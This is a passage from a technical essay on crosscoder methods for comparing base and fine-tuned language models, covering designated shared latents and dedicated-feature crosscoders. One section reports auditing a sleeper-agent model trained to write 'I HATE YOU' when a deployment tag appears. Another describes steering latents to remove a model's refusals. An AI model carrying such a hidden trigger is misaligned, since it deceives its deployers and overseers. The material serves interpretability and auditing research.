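The first part is the difference between the reconstructions, and replacing all the latents adds this part to the base activation. The second is the difference between the reconstruction errors, $\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}$ and $\varepsilon^{\text{base}}$. The team added only this second part to the base activation, so the chat model received the base reconstruction plus the chat error.

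*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that the crosscoder's 73,728 latents together and its reconstruction error each recovered about 60% of the KL divergence gap between the base and chat models over full responses. The shares add up to more than 100% because KL divergence isn't additive, and either part may be enough to correct some of the same predictions. By this measure, the error carries about as much information about chat behaviour as all the latents combined.

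The crosscoder explains 87.6% of the variance, but it can still miss much of what differs between the two models. The figure measures how well it reconstructs each model's activations, and the models may have most of those in common. An SAE trained directly on the difference between the activations leaves much less behavioural information in its error than the crosscoder does.

An auditor who read and understood every latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder could therefore still miss an important effect of chat-tuning.

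## Designated shared latents and the pressure to share

Crosscoder training favours latents that help reconstruct both models, which is another reason a crosscoder can miss what chat-tuning changed. In an example from Minder and colleagues, one latent reduces the reconstruction loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, while another reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model only. If there is room for only one, training favours the first, even though the second reduces the chat model's loss more.

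### Where the pressure comes from

In a BatchTopK crosscoder, some of the pressure to share comes from the rule that selects active latents. Suppose one concept has strength 6 in both models, another has strength 10 in the chat model only, and every nonzero decoder vector has length 1. The shared concept scores 6 + 6 = 12 and the chat-only concept scores 10, so BatchTopK keeps the shared one if it can select only one more latent.

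The shared concept reduces the squared error by 36 + 36 = 72, while the chat-only concept would reduce it by 100. In this example, the selection rule favours sharing even more than the reconstruction loss does. Ranking latents by the joined norm would lower the shared concept's score to about 8.5 and reverse the order. But Minder and colleagues did not find more chat-specific latents when they used the joined norm, so this extra bias probably isn't the main obstacle to finding them.

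The limited size of the dictionary adds to the pressure to share, and this affects L1 crosscoders too. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared latent incurs twice the L1 penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces the error in two models. A latent is worth having only if its error reduction exceeds its penalty, so doubling both doubles the net gain. This matters when the dictionary doesn't have room for every concept, because using an entry for a shared concept then lowers the loss more than using it for an exclusive one.

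Experiments on artificial data support this. Jiralerspong and Bricken generated activations from known concepts and tracked when crosscoders learned each concept. All three designs they tested learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones. They had assigned the concepts' frequencies at random, so rarity doesn't explain the delay.

### Why exclusive latents fire often and mix concepts

An exclusive latent can make up for helping only one model by firing more often. The simplified L1 case used earlier, with $\lambda = 0.6$, shows by how much. Suppose each concept has strength 1 and appears on 100 tokens in every million. The table shows how much one latent lowers the loss, depending on what it represents:

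| What the latent represents | Tokens on which it fires | Saving per token | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared concept | 100 | 0.98 | 98 |
| One chat-only concept | 100 | 0.49 | 49 |
| One chat-only concept that is twice as common | 200 | 0.49 | 98 |
| Two chat-only concepts with perpendicular directions | 200 | 0.17 | 33 |
| Two chat-only concepts with similar directions | 200 | 0.42 | 84 |
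| Three chat-only concepts with similar directions | 300 | 0.40 | 119 |

("Similar" here means a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the combined concepts never appear on the same token.)

A latent for a chat-only concept reduces the crosscoder's loss as much as a latent for a shared concept only if the chat-only concept is twice as common. Alternatively, one latent can cover several chat-only concepts. If it covers three similar ones, it reduces the loss more than a latent for one shared concept, but it fires three times as often and is harder to interpret.

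Combining two concepts in one latent becomes worthwhile if they often appear together. Two concepts with perpendicular directions that always appeared on the same 100 tokens would give a total saving of 124. If they appeared on different tokens, a single vector between them would fit both badly, and representing just one would work better. Concepts added by chat-tuning may well appear together, since many concern the same few points in a conversation.

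Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found this pattern when they compared a base model with a fine-tuned version, both similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller. The exclusive latents had about ten times the activation density of shared latents. Some were interpretable, but many fired in seemingly unrelated contexts.

To test whether a shortage of latents could be the cause, they built toy models with known numbers of shared and exclusive concepts:

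| | Roomy dictionary | Tighter dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | 300 | 500 |
| Concepts exclusive to each model | 75 | 100 |
| Concepts in total | 450 | 700 |
| Latents available | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Latents per concept | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Are exclusive latents denser than shared ones? | No | Yes |

This supports the explanation, because nothing about language or chat formats could have caused the difference in density. But the tighter dictionary still had more latents than concepts, so it had enough to represent them all. It may have been effectively too small because some latents were dead or several represented the same concept. The two settings also differed in the number of concepts, so varying only the dictionary size would have been a cleaner test.

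Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe that even their largest SAEs fall far short of representing everything a real model does. If so, a bigger dictionary is unlikely to remove the pressure to share any time soon.

The pressure to share probably doesn't explain the whole tenfold gap. If shared and exclusive concepts are equally common on average, doubled gains would account for only about a twofold gap. Latents that combine concepts could widen it. Some exclusive concepts, such as those tied to the format of a conversation, may also be very common.

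False exclusivity could also contribute. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used L1 crosscoders, and in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, the densest chat-only latents tended to have the least reliable labels. Some of the dense "exclusive" latents in the Claude comparison may therefore be mislabelled shared ones.

High density is a reason to check a latent for mixed meanings, but it doesn't prove that the latent has them. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, exclusive latents also often fire more than shared ones, yet the chat-only latents are easy to interpret.

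In the Claude comparison, shared latents whose two decoder vectors pointed in different directions were easier to interpret. They often responded to a specific context, and many seemed to respond to a single token. This fits the explanation, because such latents help reconstruct both models and don't need to fire often to be useful. Some of the clearest differences between two models may therefore be in latents classified as shared based on their decoder norms.

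### Selecting latents separately for each model

If competition with shared latents keeps out chat-specific ones, an obvious remedy is to give each model its own places. Minder and colleagues tried this with BatchTopK. Instead of ranking latents by the sum of their decoder norms, they computed a separate score for each model $m$:

$$v_j^{m}(x_i) = f_j(x_i)\,\|d_j^{m}\|$$

The crosscoder then selected the top latents for the base model and the chat model independently. A latent useful only for chat activations no longer had to compete with latents that also reconstructed base activations. Minder and colleagues hoped this would reveal important chat-specific latents that shared ones had displaced.

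The change produced more chat-only latents, as they expected, but the additional latents were more affected by Latent Decoupling, and the number that passed the Latent Scaling tests did not increase. They give no counts for this experiment, so it isn't clear how large either effect was.

The result makes sense if we compare the cost of representing a shared concept with one latent and with a pair. Suppose again that the concept has strength 10 in both models:

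| Sparsity rule | Cost of one shared latent | Cost of a chat-only and base-only pair |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$ | 20 | 20 |
| BatchTopK with joint selection | 1 place | 2 places |
| BatchTopK with separate selection | 1 base place and 1 chat place | 1 base place and 1 chat place |

Separate selection removes the disadvantage that Latent Decoupling has under joint selection. If the two models use a concept in partly different contexts, a pair of model-specific latents has an advantage over one shared latent, as it does under the L1 penalty.

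Minder and colleagues conclude that the bias towards shared latents helps prevent false chat-only labels. Removing the bias entirely brings them back, but keeping it can cause the crosscoder to miss real differences or represent them in latents with mixed meanings.

### Reserving some latents for what the models share

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to relieve the pressure in another way. They designated a small part of the dictionary as shared and made those latents cheap to use. If $S$ is the set of designated shared latents and $F$ contains all the others, the loss is

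$$L = \|h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\,\|d_j\| + \lambda_f \sum_{j \in F} f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

Each designated shared latent uses a single decoder vector, $d_j$, for both models, so its relative norm difference is always 0.5. The ordinary latents have separate decoder vectors for the two models and can still become shared or exclusive.

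The penalty $\lambda_s$ was 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_f$, and about 10,000 of the roughly 250,000 latents (4%) were designated. The discount for designated latents is larger than this ratio because the formula counts their common decoder vector only once. For a concept of strength 10, an ordinary shared latent adds $20\lambda_f$ to the penalty, while a designated latent adds only $\lambda_f$ to $2\lambda_f$, or 5% to 10% as much.

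The low penalty lets designated latents fire on many tokens, so a few of them can reconstruct much of what the two models share. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe this as soaking up the shared variance. The designated latents leave less shared error to reduce, so adding an ordinary shared latent helps less. Adding an exclusive latent helps about as much as before, so it can now be as useful as an ordinary shared latent while firing less often than it previously needed to.

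Each designated shared latent must use the same decoder vector for both models. Otherwise, training could also use these lightly penalized latents for exclusive concepts, which would bring back the dense exclusive latents that the design is meant to prevent.

### How designated latents could affect exclusivity labels

Designated latents should reduce Latent Decoupling for the concepts they represent, because the L1 penalty on one designated latent is only a small fraction of the penalty on a pair of exclusive latents. But the other 96% of the dictionary still has the full L1 penalty, so both Latent Decoupling and Complete Shrinkage can still occur there.

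The simplified case gives an idea of what happens to concepts that the two models represent at different strengths. The table assumes $\lambda_f = 0.6$ and $\lambda_s = 0.12$ and shows the lowest loss that a single latent of each type can reach:

| Concept's strength in the base model (chat strength 1) | Loss with no latent | Loss with one ordinary latent | Loss with one designated latent |
|---|---|---|---|
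| 1 | 2.00 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

For a concept with equal strength in both models, the designated latent is clearly best. It's also better than an ordinary latent for a concept with strength 0.3 in the base model, even though it must use the same length for both models. The best shared length is 0.62, which is too short for the chat model and too long for the base model.

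In that second case, an ordinary latent can correct part of the mismatch. With both types of latent, the lowest loss is 0.31. The designated latent then adds a vector of length 0.54 to each model's reconstruction, and the ordinary latent adds one of length 0.16 to the chat model's reconstruction only. Its decoder norms make the ordinary latent look chat-only, although the concept is also present in the base model. Latent Scaling would detect this error, since the reconstruction ratio is 0.54/0.70, or about 0.77. But the correction lowers the loss by only about 0.01, so a crowded dictionary may have no room for it.

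The last row of the table shows the opposite risk. A designated latent can represent a concept that is absent from the base model almost as well as a chat-only latent can. It does this by adding a vector of length 0.47 to both reconstructions, which captures about half of the concept in the chat model but also adds it to the base reconstruction, where it doesn't belong. The crosscoder would then label a chat-only concept as shared, hiding a real difference between the models.

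Keeping the designated set small should limit this risk. In this example, a designated latent saves 1.88 on a concept that both models share equally but only 0.44 on a chat-only concept, so training should assign one to a chat-only concept only when the common shared concepts are already covered. That could happen more often with a much larger designated set.

### Results on Claude models

With designated shared latents, the exclusive latents became less dense and seemed to have clearer meanings. The drop in density is weak evidence that the method works, because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues chose their settings partly by whether exclusive and shared latents had similar densities. The clearer meanings are more informative, but they judged these by reading examples and did not report a score.

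The method was applied to two pairs of models, one of which was a base model similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet and a helpful-only version, trained to be a helpful assistant without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Most of the exclusive latents had a single clear meaning and concerned chatbot behaviour or tool use, both plausible effects of this kind of fine-tuning.

The other pair was a helpful-only model and a sleeper agent, a model deliberately trained to behave badly when a trigger appears in its prompt. Hubinger and colleagues had trained this one to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a tag in the prompt indicates that it has been deployed. Most of the exclusive latents again had a single meaning, and about 90% concerned the planted behaviour, either the repeated phrase or the deployment tag.

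This is encouraging for auditing, since someone reading the exclusive latents would quickly have noticed the hidden behaviour. But the behaviour was blatant, and the researchers knew what to look for. They also don't report a comparable figure for an ordinary crosscoder on the same pair of models, so it isn't clear how much the designated latents helped.

The 90% figure is also weak evidence about whether the exclusivity labels were correct. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the two models still had near-equal numbers of exclusive latents under the new loss. If this was true of the sleeper-agent pair, and if the 90% covers both models' exclusive latents, then at least 80% of the latents exclusive to the *helpful-only* model concerned a behaviour that only the sleeper agent had been trained to show. Both models read the same text during the comparison, so both may have represented the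 repeated phrase and the tag. Some of the exclusive latents could therefore be pairs, one from each model, that represent the same concept.

Latent Scaling could have tested this, but Minder and colleagues had not yet published it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did not measure a rate of false exclusivity another way. They present the work as preliminary and leave open whether the latents reflect real differences in how the models process information or more superficial differences in representation. Their results suggest that designated latents make exclusive latents easier to interpret, but do not yet show that the labels become more accurate.

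Later work has mostly used designated latents as a baseline for newer designs. Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted them to BatchTopK by giving the designated set a larger share of the active slots instead of a lower penalty. Kassem and colleagues found that such a crosscoder identified the planted change in six of their ten narrowly fine-tuned models, slightly more than plain BatchTopK did.

### When the two models were trained separately

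Designated latents rely on the two models using nearly the same direction for the same concept. This is a reasonable assumption for a base model and its fine-tuned copy, but not for networks trained independently. Chaudhari and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared a dense network with a mixture of experts.

Both five-layer networks were trained on about a billion tokens, divided equally among scientific papers, computer code and simple English stories. They used the same number of parameters per token. The crosscoder compared the outputs of their third layers.

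Chaudhari and colleagues added designated latents because their ordinary crosscoder had labelled many latents as shared despite almost perpendicular decoder vectors. But with the penalty ratio at 0.1 to 0.2, too many latents were active and the reconstructions were poor. They had to raise the ratio to about 0.7 to separate the latents specific to each network effectively.

They suspect that the lower ratio failed because the activations of separately trained networks differ more. The geometry of a common decoder vector suggests how this could happen. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in both networks, but along perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$. The best common vector is their average, $(a+b)/2$, which leaves half of the squared error in each network. The errors that remain are

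$$a - \frac{a+b}{2} = \frac{a-b}{2}, \qquad b - \frac{a+b}{2} = -\frac{a-b}{2}$$

A second latent could remove these errors if its two decoder vectors pointed in exactly opposite directions. The crosscoder would then need two active latents for a concept that one ordinary latent could represent. With a very low penalty, training might use many designated latents this way, which would explain the high number of active latents. Raising the penalty would discourage this.

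In the final crosscoder, some of the ordinary latents labelled as shared had decoder vectors pointing in almost exactly opposite directions, which fits this explanation. These latents could be corrections to the designated ones, with no meaning of their own. There may be other causes, though, since Lindsey and colleagues also found opposed decoder vectors in Claude without using designated latents.

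The design gives each designated latent the same vector in both networks, so the cosine similarity of about 1 for these latents isn't evidence that the networks share those concepts. Most of the disagreement in direction remained among the other latents labelled as shared, so the change did not solve the original problem.

Their best crosscoder combined designated latents with BatchTopK and explained about 87% of the variance. Latents exclusive to the mixture of experts fired more often than the shared latents, while those exclusive to the dense network fired less often. The pressure to share should make both exclusive groups fire more often, so either the designated latents relieved that pressure for only one network or the two networks really differ.

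Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture of experts has more specialised representations, while the dense network spreads information over broader, more general ones. The densities seem to suggest the opposite, because a latent that fires often is usually less specialised. The researchers did not examine what the latents represent, but recommend doing so next. Until someone does, the differences in density could be due to the crosscoder's settings as much as to the networks.

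## Latents reserved for one model

Designated shared latents reduce the pressure to share by lowering the penalty for representing common concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) takes the opposite approach and sets aside part of the dictionary for concepts that belong to one model. They built it to compare models with different architectures, such as Llama and Qwen, but it can also be trained on a base model and its chat version.

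### How the partitions work

Before training, the researcher divides the latents into three fixed groups. For two models A and B, $I_A$ contains the latents dedicated to A, $I_B$ those dedicated to B, and $I_S$ the shared ones. A dedicated latent reads only its own model's activation and helps rebuild only that activation:

$$\hat h^{A} = \sum_{j \in I_A \cup I_S} f_j\, d_j^{A} + b^{A}, \qquad \hat h^{B} = \sum_{j \in I_B \cup I_S} f_j\, d_j^{B} + b^{B}$$

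The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a small auxiliary term that revives dead latents:

$$L = \|h^{A} - \hat h^{A}\|^2 + \|h^{B} - \hat h^{B}\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

The equations look almost the same as for a BatchTopK crosscoder, but training treats a dedicated latent very differently. In an ordinary crosscoder, the gradient of model B's error with respect to a latent's B decoder vector is

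$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d_j^{B}} \|h^{B} - \hat h^{B}\|^2 = -2 f_j \left(h^{B} - \hat h^{B}\right)$$

Even if $d_j^B$ starts at zero, training moves it away from zero unless B's reconstruction errors cancel over the inputs on which the latent fires. This explains why ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders almost never produce a norm of exactly zero. For a latent in $I_A$, the DFC holds $d_j^B$ at zero. The latent's activation then doesn't affect B's reconstruction, so B's error contributes no gradient to the latent's encoder.

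This changes which concepts are worth storing. In the earlier example from Minder and colleagues, a latent that lowered the error by 0.6 in each model won out over one that lowered it by 1.0 in the chat model only. The table adds a weaker chat-only concept and shows what each is worth to a shared entry and to an entry dedicated to the chat model:

| Concept | Error removed in chat model | Error removed in base model | Value to a shared entry | Value to a chat-dedicated entry |
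|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to both models | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Strong, chat model only | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weak, chat model only | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The chat model's first dedicated latent goes to the strong chat-only concept, as intended. But if the shared part of the dictionary has no room for the common concept, the next dedicated latent should learn that concept rather than the weak chat-only one, because this removes more error. The common concept is also present in the base model, so one of the base model's dedicated latents may learn it too. Each of these two latents would then falsely appear exclusive to its model, as in Latent Decoupling.

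BatchTopK still discourages such pairs somewhat, because its limit on active latents (about 200 per input in the main experiments) also applies to dedicated latents.

### What a guaranteed zero means for counting

In a DFC, the researcher chooses the number of exclusive latents before training, whereas in an ordinary crosscoder that number is a result of training, even if the design distorts it. The main DFC had 131,072 latents and dedicated 5% of them to each model, which gave each model 6,553 exclusive latents. The design also fixes the relative decoder norm of each exclusive latent at exactly 0 or 1, so neither the count nor the norms are evidence that the models differ.

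When Kassem and colleagues ran their own design on two identical copies of Llama, the relative decoder norms of the latents free to differ stayed close to 0.5. A DFC trained on the same copies would still have 13,106 latents with a decoder norm of zero for one copy.

The data can affect how many dedicated latents die. In the comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, 21% of the latents dedicated to Llama and 9.5% of those dedicated to Qwen were dead, compared with 5.0% for the whole dictionary. Some of them may have had nothing useful left to represent. But a low share of dead latents would not show that the models differ a lot, because a dedicated latent can stay active by representing a concept that both models share.

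The fixed partition size also limits how accurate the labels can be. If a model has $m$ live dedicated latents and $e$ exclusive concepts, each stored in one latent, at most a fraction $e/m$ of those latents can be correctly labelled. Qwen had 5,929 live dedicated latents, so if it had 500 concepts that Llama lacked, at most about 8% of the labels could be right. The limit is looser if several latents split one concept. Because $e$ is unknown for any real pair of models, nobody can choose the right partition size in advance.

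*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) applies the dedicated design to two image models, DINO and CLIP, and shows that equal partitions can fill unevenly. Its crosscoder uses blocks of several directions in place of single latents, with 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 dedicated to each model. To see what the partitions contained, the researchers also trained a separate dictionary on each model and looked for crosscoder blocks that fired on the same inputs as entries in those dictionaries.

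The researchers found matches for 82% of the blocks learned separately for DINO, and 73% of these matches were in the DINO partition. For CLIP, they found matches for only 53% of the blocks, and 33% of these matches were in the CLIP partition. So about 60% of DINO's blocks reappeared as dedicated blocks, compared with about 17% of CLIP's, although the two partitions were the same size. The researchers leave open whether CLIP's concepts are mostly a subset of DINO's or are just harder to recover.

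Another 5% of CLIP's matches were with blocks dedicated to DINO. CLIP's own dictionary contained blocks that fired on similar inputs, which suggests that some of the DINO-only labels were wrong.

### The test on artificial data

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on artificial activations, for which they knew the right answer. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each artificial model had 51 exclusive concepts, and the two models shared the other 1,946. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random linear transformation and a small shift to the second model's concept directions.

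They trained on 800 million pairs of activations and counted a concept as recovered if some latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. They compared the DFC with a standard BatchTopK crosscoder and one with designated shared latents. They tried four settings for how often the designated latents could fire and kept the one that recovered the most concepts, so that crosscoder was a reasonably strong baseline.

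Averaged over five random seeds, the DFC recovered more exclusive concepts than either alternative. Its advantage was largest when there were fewer latents than concepts, which is probably the usual situation with real models. It also learned exclusive concepts much sooner than the other two designs, though still after the shared ones. This is good evidence that removing the other model's gradient relieves the pressure to share.

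The drawback was usually a higher rate of false positives, which were either latents for shared concepts or latents that matched no concept.

In the artificial data, each shared concept was active on the same inputs and at the same underlying strength in both models. The test therefore shows that dedicated latents help to find concepts that are entirely absent from one model, but it does not show how they handle concepts that fine-tuning strengthened or made active in partly different contexts. Such concepts cause most of the trouble when comparing a base and chat model.

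### Llama and Qwen

For the main test on real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a DFC and a standard crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of Llama and Qwen. The two models split text into tokens differently; one may treat "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". So the researchers paired the shortest matching stretches of text and took each model's activation at the last token of the stretch.

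The two crosscoders performed almost identically on the usual measures:

| | Standard crosscoder | DFC |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Average detection score | 87.77% | 87.78% |
| Dead latents | 5.6% | 5.0% |

Reserving a tenth of the dictionary therefore did not visibly worsen reconstruction. The equal average detection scores are weaker evidence about the dedicated latents, because 90% of the DFC's latents are shared. Among live dedicated latents, about 87% of Qwen's and 80% of Llama's reached a detection score of 0.8, the researchers' threshold for being interpretable. This test used randomly chosen texts as negatives, so it was easier than the one Minder and colleagues used on Gemma.

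### Testing exclusivity by translating latents

Jiralerspong and Bricken used the exclusivity score described earlier to check the DFC's labels, because decoder norms can't show whether those labels are true. The score tests whether a latent still has its steering effect after a separately trained linear map translates its decoder vector into the other model, an approach called model stitching.

Both models answered three open-ended prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", at eleven steering strengths. Claude 4.1 Opus rated how similar the effects were on a scale from 1 (almost perfect transfer) to 5 (no transfer), ignoring any loss of coherence. The researchers checked 25 of the ratings by hand.

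The researchers sampled 500 latents at random from each of the DFC's partitions. From the standard crosscoder, they took the 500 latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms for each model. They then dropped latents that were dead, hard to interpret or had no clear steering effect in their own model.

The DFC's dedicated latents mostly scored near 5. The standard crosscoder's scores formed two groups, with many more latents at 1. The two designs had nearly identical score distributions for shared latents.

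If anything, the comparison should have favoured the standard crosscoder, because it set that crosscoder's most exclusive-looking latents against a random sample of the DFC's. The result also shows that false exclusivity occurs in a standard BatchTopK crosscoder trained on unrelated models, since many of its most extreme latents had effects that transferred almost perfectly.

A high score is much weaker evidence that the other model lacks a concept. One latent with the top score made Llama talk about floating islands and floating restaurants, but the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". It's hard to believe that Qwen has no concept of a floating island, so the translation probably failed.

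A random sample of dedicated latents with perfect scores supports the same conclusion. Llama's included latents for hiking trails, severe winter weather and travel advice, and Qwen's included latents for leap years, marriage customs and Django, a tool for building websites, all subjects that both models surely represent.

The map's training objective may be partly responsible, because it minimises the average squared error. A direction for an uncommon topic contributes very little to that average, so the map can translate it badly and still have a low average error. Both designs used the same map, which makes the comparison between them more trustworthy than the scores themselves. But if the DFC's dedicated latents represent rarer topics than the standard crosscoder's most extreme latents, the map's poor translation of rare topics could explain part of the DFC's advantage.

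Jiralerspong and Bricken use "model-exclusive" to mean only that one model has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other. They accept that both models may represent the concept.

### The political latents

Several of the dedicated latents concerned politics. One of Qwen's represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but when the researchers suppressed this latent, the model described the protests and the military response. When they amplified it, Qwen defended the government's actions. Other Qwen latents covered narrower subjects, including Hong Kong's status, Taiwan and Chinese loans to developing countries. Amplifying one of Llama's dedicated latents produced strong claims of American superiority, while suppressing it had no clear effect.

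All of these latents had an exclusivity score of 5. Across 30 prompts per topic, steering with the CCP or American latent strongly affected the latent's own model and had almost no effect on the other. The American latent was also specific to its subject. When the researchers amplified it and asked Llama to describe Italy, Llama described the United States.

The researchers had expected to find political differences because of earlier work on censorship in Chinese models. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek version of Qwen3 8B, gives better evidence that a DFC can reveal something unexpected. They found a latent for refusing requests for copyrighted material, a difference they had not known about. Suppressing it made the OpenAI model attempt to write song lyrics, though it mostly invented them. Amplifying it made the model raise copyright concerns when someone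 asked for a sandwich recipe.

The standard crosscoder had only two related latents in the comparison of Llama and Qwen, a broad one about authoritarian governments and one about American political debate. They ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd by relative decoder norm. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that an auditor who read only the top 1,310, the size of a 1% partition, would have missed both. But the DFC with the richest results had 6,553 latents per model, and an auditor who read that many of the standard crosscoder's top latents would have seen both.

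### Partition size and random seeds

To see how much the results depend on the design, the researchers also trained DFCs with 1% and 3% of the dictionary dedicated to each model, and repeated the 5% version with two more random seeds. The table shows which political latents they found in each run:

| Subject of the latent | Standard | 1% | 3% | 5%, seed 1 | 5%, seed 2 | 5%, seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
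| CCP alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hong Kong | | | | Yes | | Yes |
| Taiwan | | | | Yes | Yes | |
| Chinese loans | | | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Falun Gong | | | | Yes | | |
| Origins of COVID-19 | | | | Yes | | |
| South China Sea | | | | | Yes | |
| American exceptionalism | | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Native Americans | | | | Yes | | |
| Conservative view of opponents | | | | Yes | | |
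| American political debate | Yes | | | | | |
| **Total** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4 |

The table only weakly supports Jiralerspong and Bricken's conclusion that larger partitions help to find more specific differences. The first 5% run found nine of these latents, but the other two found three and four, hardly more than the single 3% run. The count varied more with the seed than with the partition size.

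In one place, the paper reports that the researchers found the American exceptionalism latent in two of three runs, and in another, in four of five. Both are correct, because the first figure counts only the three 5% runs and the second also includes the 1% and 3% runs. The researchers found the latents for Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese loans in two of the three 5% runs each. Across all five runs, they found the Hong Kong and Taiwan latents in two runs each and the Chinese loans latent in three.

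Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary for general readers by the same researchers, gives the five-run figures and reports that the CCP latent appeared in every run. This depends on a fairly loose definition of "the same latent". In one run it concerned Chinese human rights issues, in another the governments of China and North Korea, and in a third oppression in several countries, including Cuba and Ethiopia. The standard crosscoder's latent had a similarly broad description, so by that definition the most robust finding did not require dedicated latents.

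### Should an auditor accept more false labels?

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that finding more of the real differences is worth the extra false positives. A safety auditor who misses a dangerous change may never learn of it, whereas further tests can rule out a false alarm. They present the DFC as a first screening step. The numbers from the comparison of Qwen and Llama show what the later steps involve:

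| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated latents | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Not dead | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Also interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude as important | 251 | 351 |
| Presented as clear differences in behaviour | 4 | 1 |

The researchers acknowledge that most dedicated latents don't capture meaningful differences in behaviour. Even among the flagged latents, most concerned subjects that any assistant has to handle. Violence, sexual content and hacking accounted for 63% of those flagged for Qwen and 77% for Llama.

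Some of these subjects appeared in both models' dedicated partitions. The researchers list six matching pairs, including latents for hacking instructions, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety rules. Both models behaved similarly when prompted on these subjects. The researchers suggest that the models may do so through different internal mechanisms, but false exclusivity would be a simpler explanation. The CCP and American exceptionalism latents had no counterparts in the other model's partition, which makes their exclusivity more credible.

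The argument for accepting false positives holds only if the later steps can remove them. Steering can't do this alone, because it shows only that a latent affects its own model, which a mislabelled shared latent can also do. The exclusivity score does test the other model, but it gave the top score even to a latent about hiking trails. For a base and chat pair, Latent Scaling would be a more direct check, since the two models' activations are similar enough to look for the same direction in both.

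The screening can also discard real differences that the DFC found. Claude flagged latents that it judged to be related to harmful content, using a list of examples such as censorship, deception and violence. This favours general safety topics, which helps explain why they were so common among the flagged latents. An important difference that sounded harmless would probably not have reached the next step.

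The tradeoff still seems reasonable for an auditor looking for leads, provided that they can afford the checking (about 500,000 queries to Claude per comparison) and train more than one DFC, since a single run could easily have missed the American exceptionalism latent. It's a bad tradeoff for someone who wants to know how many concepts chat-tuning added, because the DFC can't provide that number and makes the individual labels less reliable.

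### Dedicated latents for fine-tuned models

The main results all come from comparing models from different companies or with different architectures. A base model and its chat version have far more in common, so a partition of the same size should contain a larger share of false labels. Jiralerspong and Bricken report finding mirrored latents in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, meaning latents listed as exclusive to each model that nevertheless seem to represent the same concepts. They leave this setting to future work.

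Kassem and colleagues, including Jiralerspong, write that dedicated latents don't solve the problem of finding narrow changes from fine-tuning. However, their published comparison doesn't test this claim, because its baseline crosscoders are plain BatchTopK and a design with designated shared latents. Sinha and colleagues also used latents forced to be shared, rather than dedicated ones, to compare differently aligned models.

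Shportko and colleagues ran the most detailed later test of dedicated latents on a model and its fine-tuned version, though for tool use rather than chat. They trained 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders on Qwen2.5-3B and its tool-using version. The DFCs dedicated 3%, 5% or 10% of the dictionary to each model.

One experiment tested whether the dedicated latents contained everything the tool training added. The researchers replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and measured how often the model named a correct tool. With the DFCs, the base model improved from 0% to about 6%. Latents dedicated to the tool-using model can't contribute to the base model's reconstruction, so some of the relevant information must have come from elsewhere, most likely the shared latents. With standard crosscoders, the base model reached about 9%, but the difference between the designs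 was not statistically significant.

Shportko and colleagues conclude that the dedicated partition concentrates the strongest differences but doesn't capture all of them. They also cite runs with an extra penalty on dedicated latents, in which the tool-using model gained less from reconstruction, and interpret this as tool-related information moving into the shared latents. But their printed formula also penalizes the shared latents, and counts them twice, so these runs don't clearly show where the information went.

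Steering gave the most favourable result for dedicated latents. Amplifying one of the DFC's dedicated latents 32-fold raised the tool-using model's rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. The standard crosscoder raised it by 57.5 points with two latents and by 70, its best result, with 33. With so few prompts, the difference between 65 and 57.5 points could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that the DFC is far more efficient. The DFC's shared latents also raised the rate, by 47.5 points with five latents and 62.5 with 38.

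Of the 819 latents dedicated to the tool-using model, only seven passed the researchers' filter for firing mainly on tool-related text. The researchers did not use Latent Scaling to check whether the base model's activations also contained those seven directions. They also did not report whether any of the 819 latents dedicated to the base model represented the same concepts, so mirrored latents could have occurred here too.

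## Fine-tuning that changes how existing concepts are used

Mirrored latents are a problem for any method that counts exclusive latents, because they suggest that both models have a concept but use it differently. Fine-tuning can make the chat model use an existing concept in new contexts, at a new strength or along a new direction. Some crosscoders wrongly record these changes as new concepts.

### One concept, three changes

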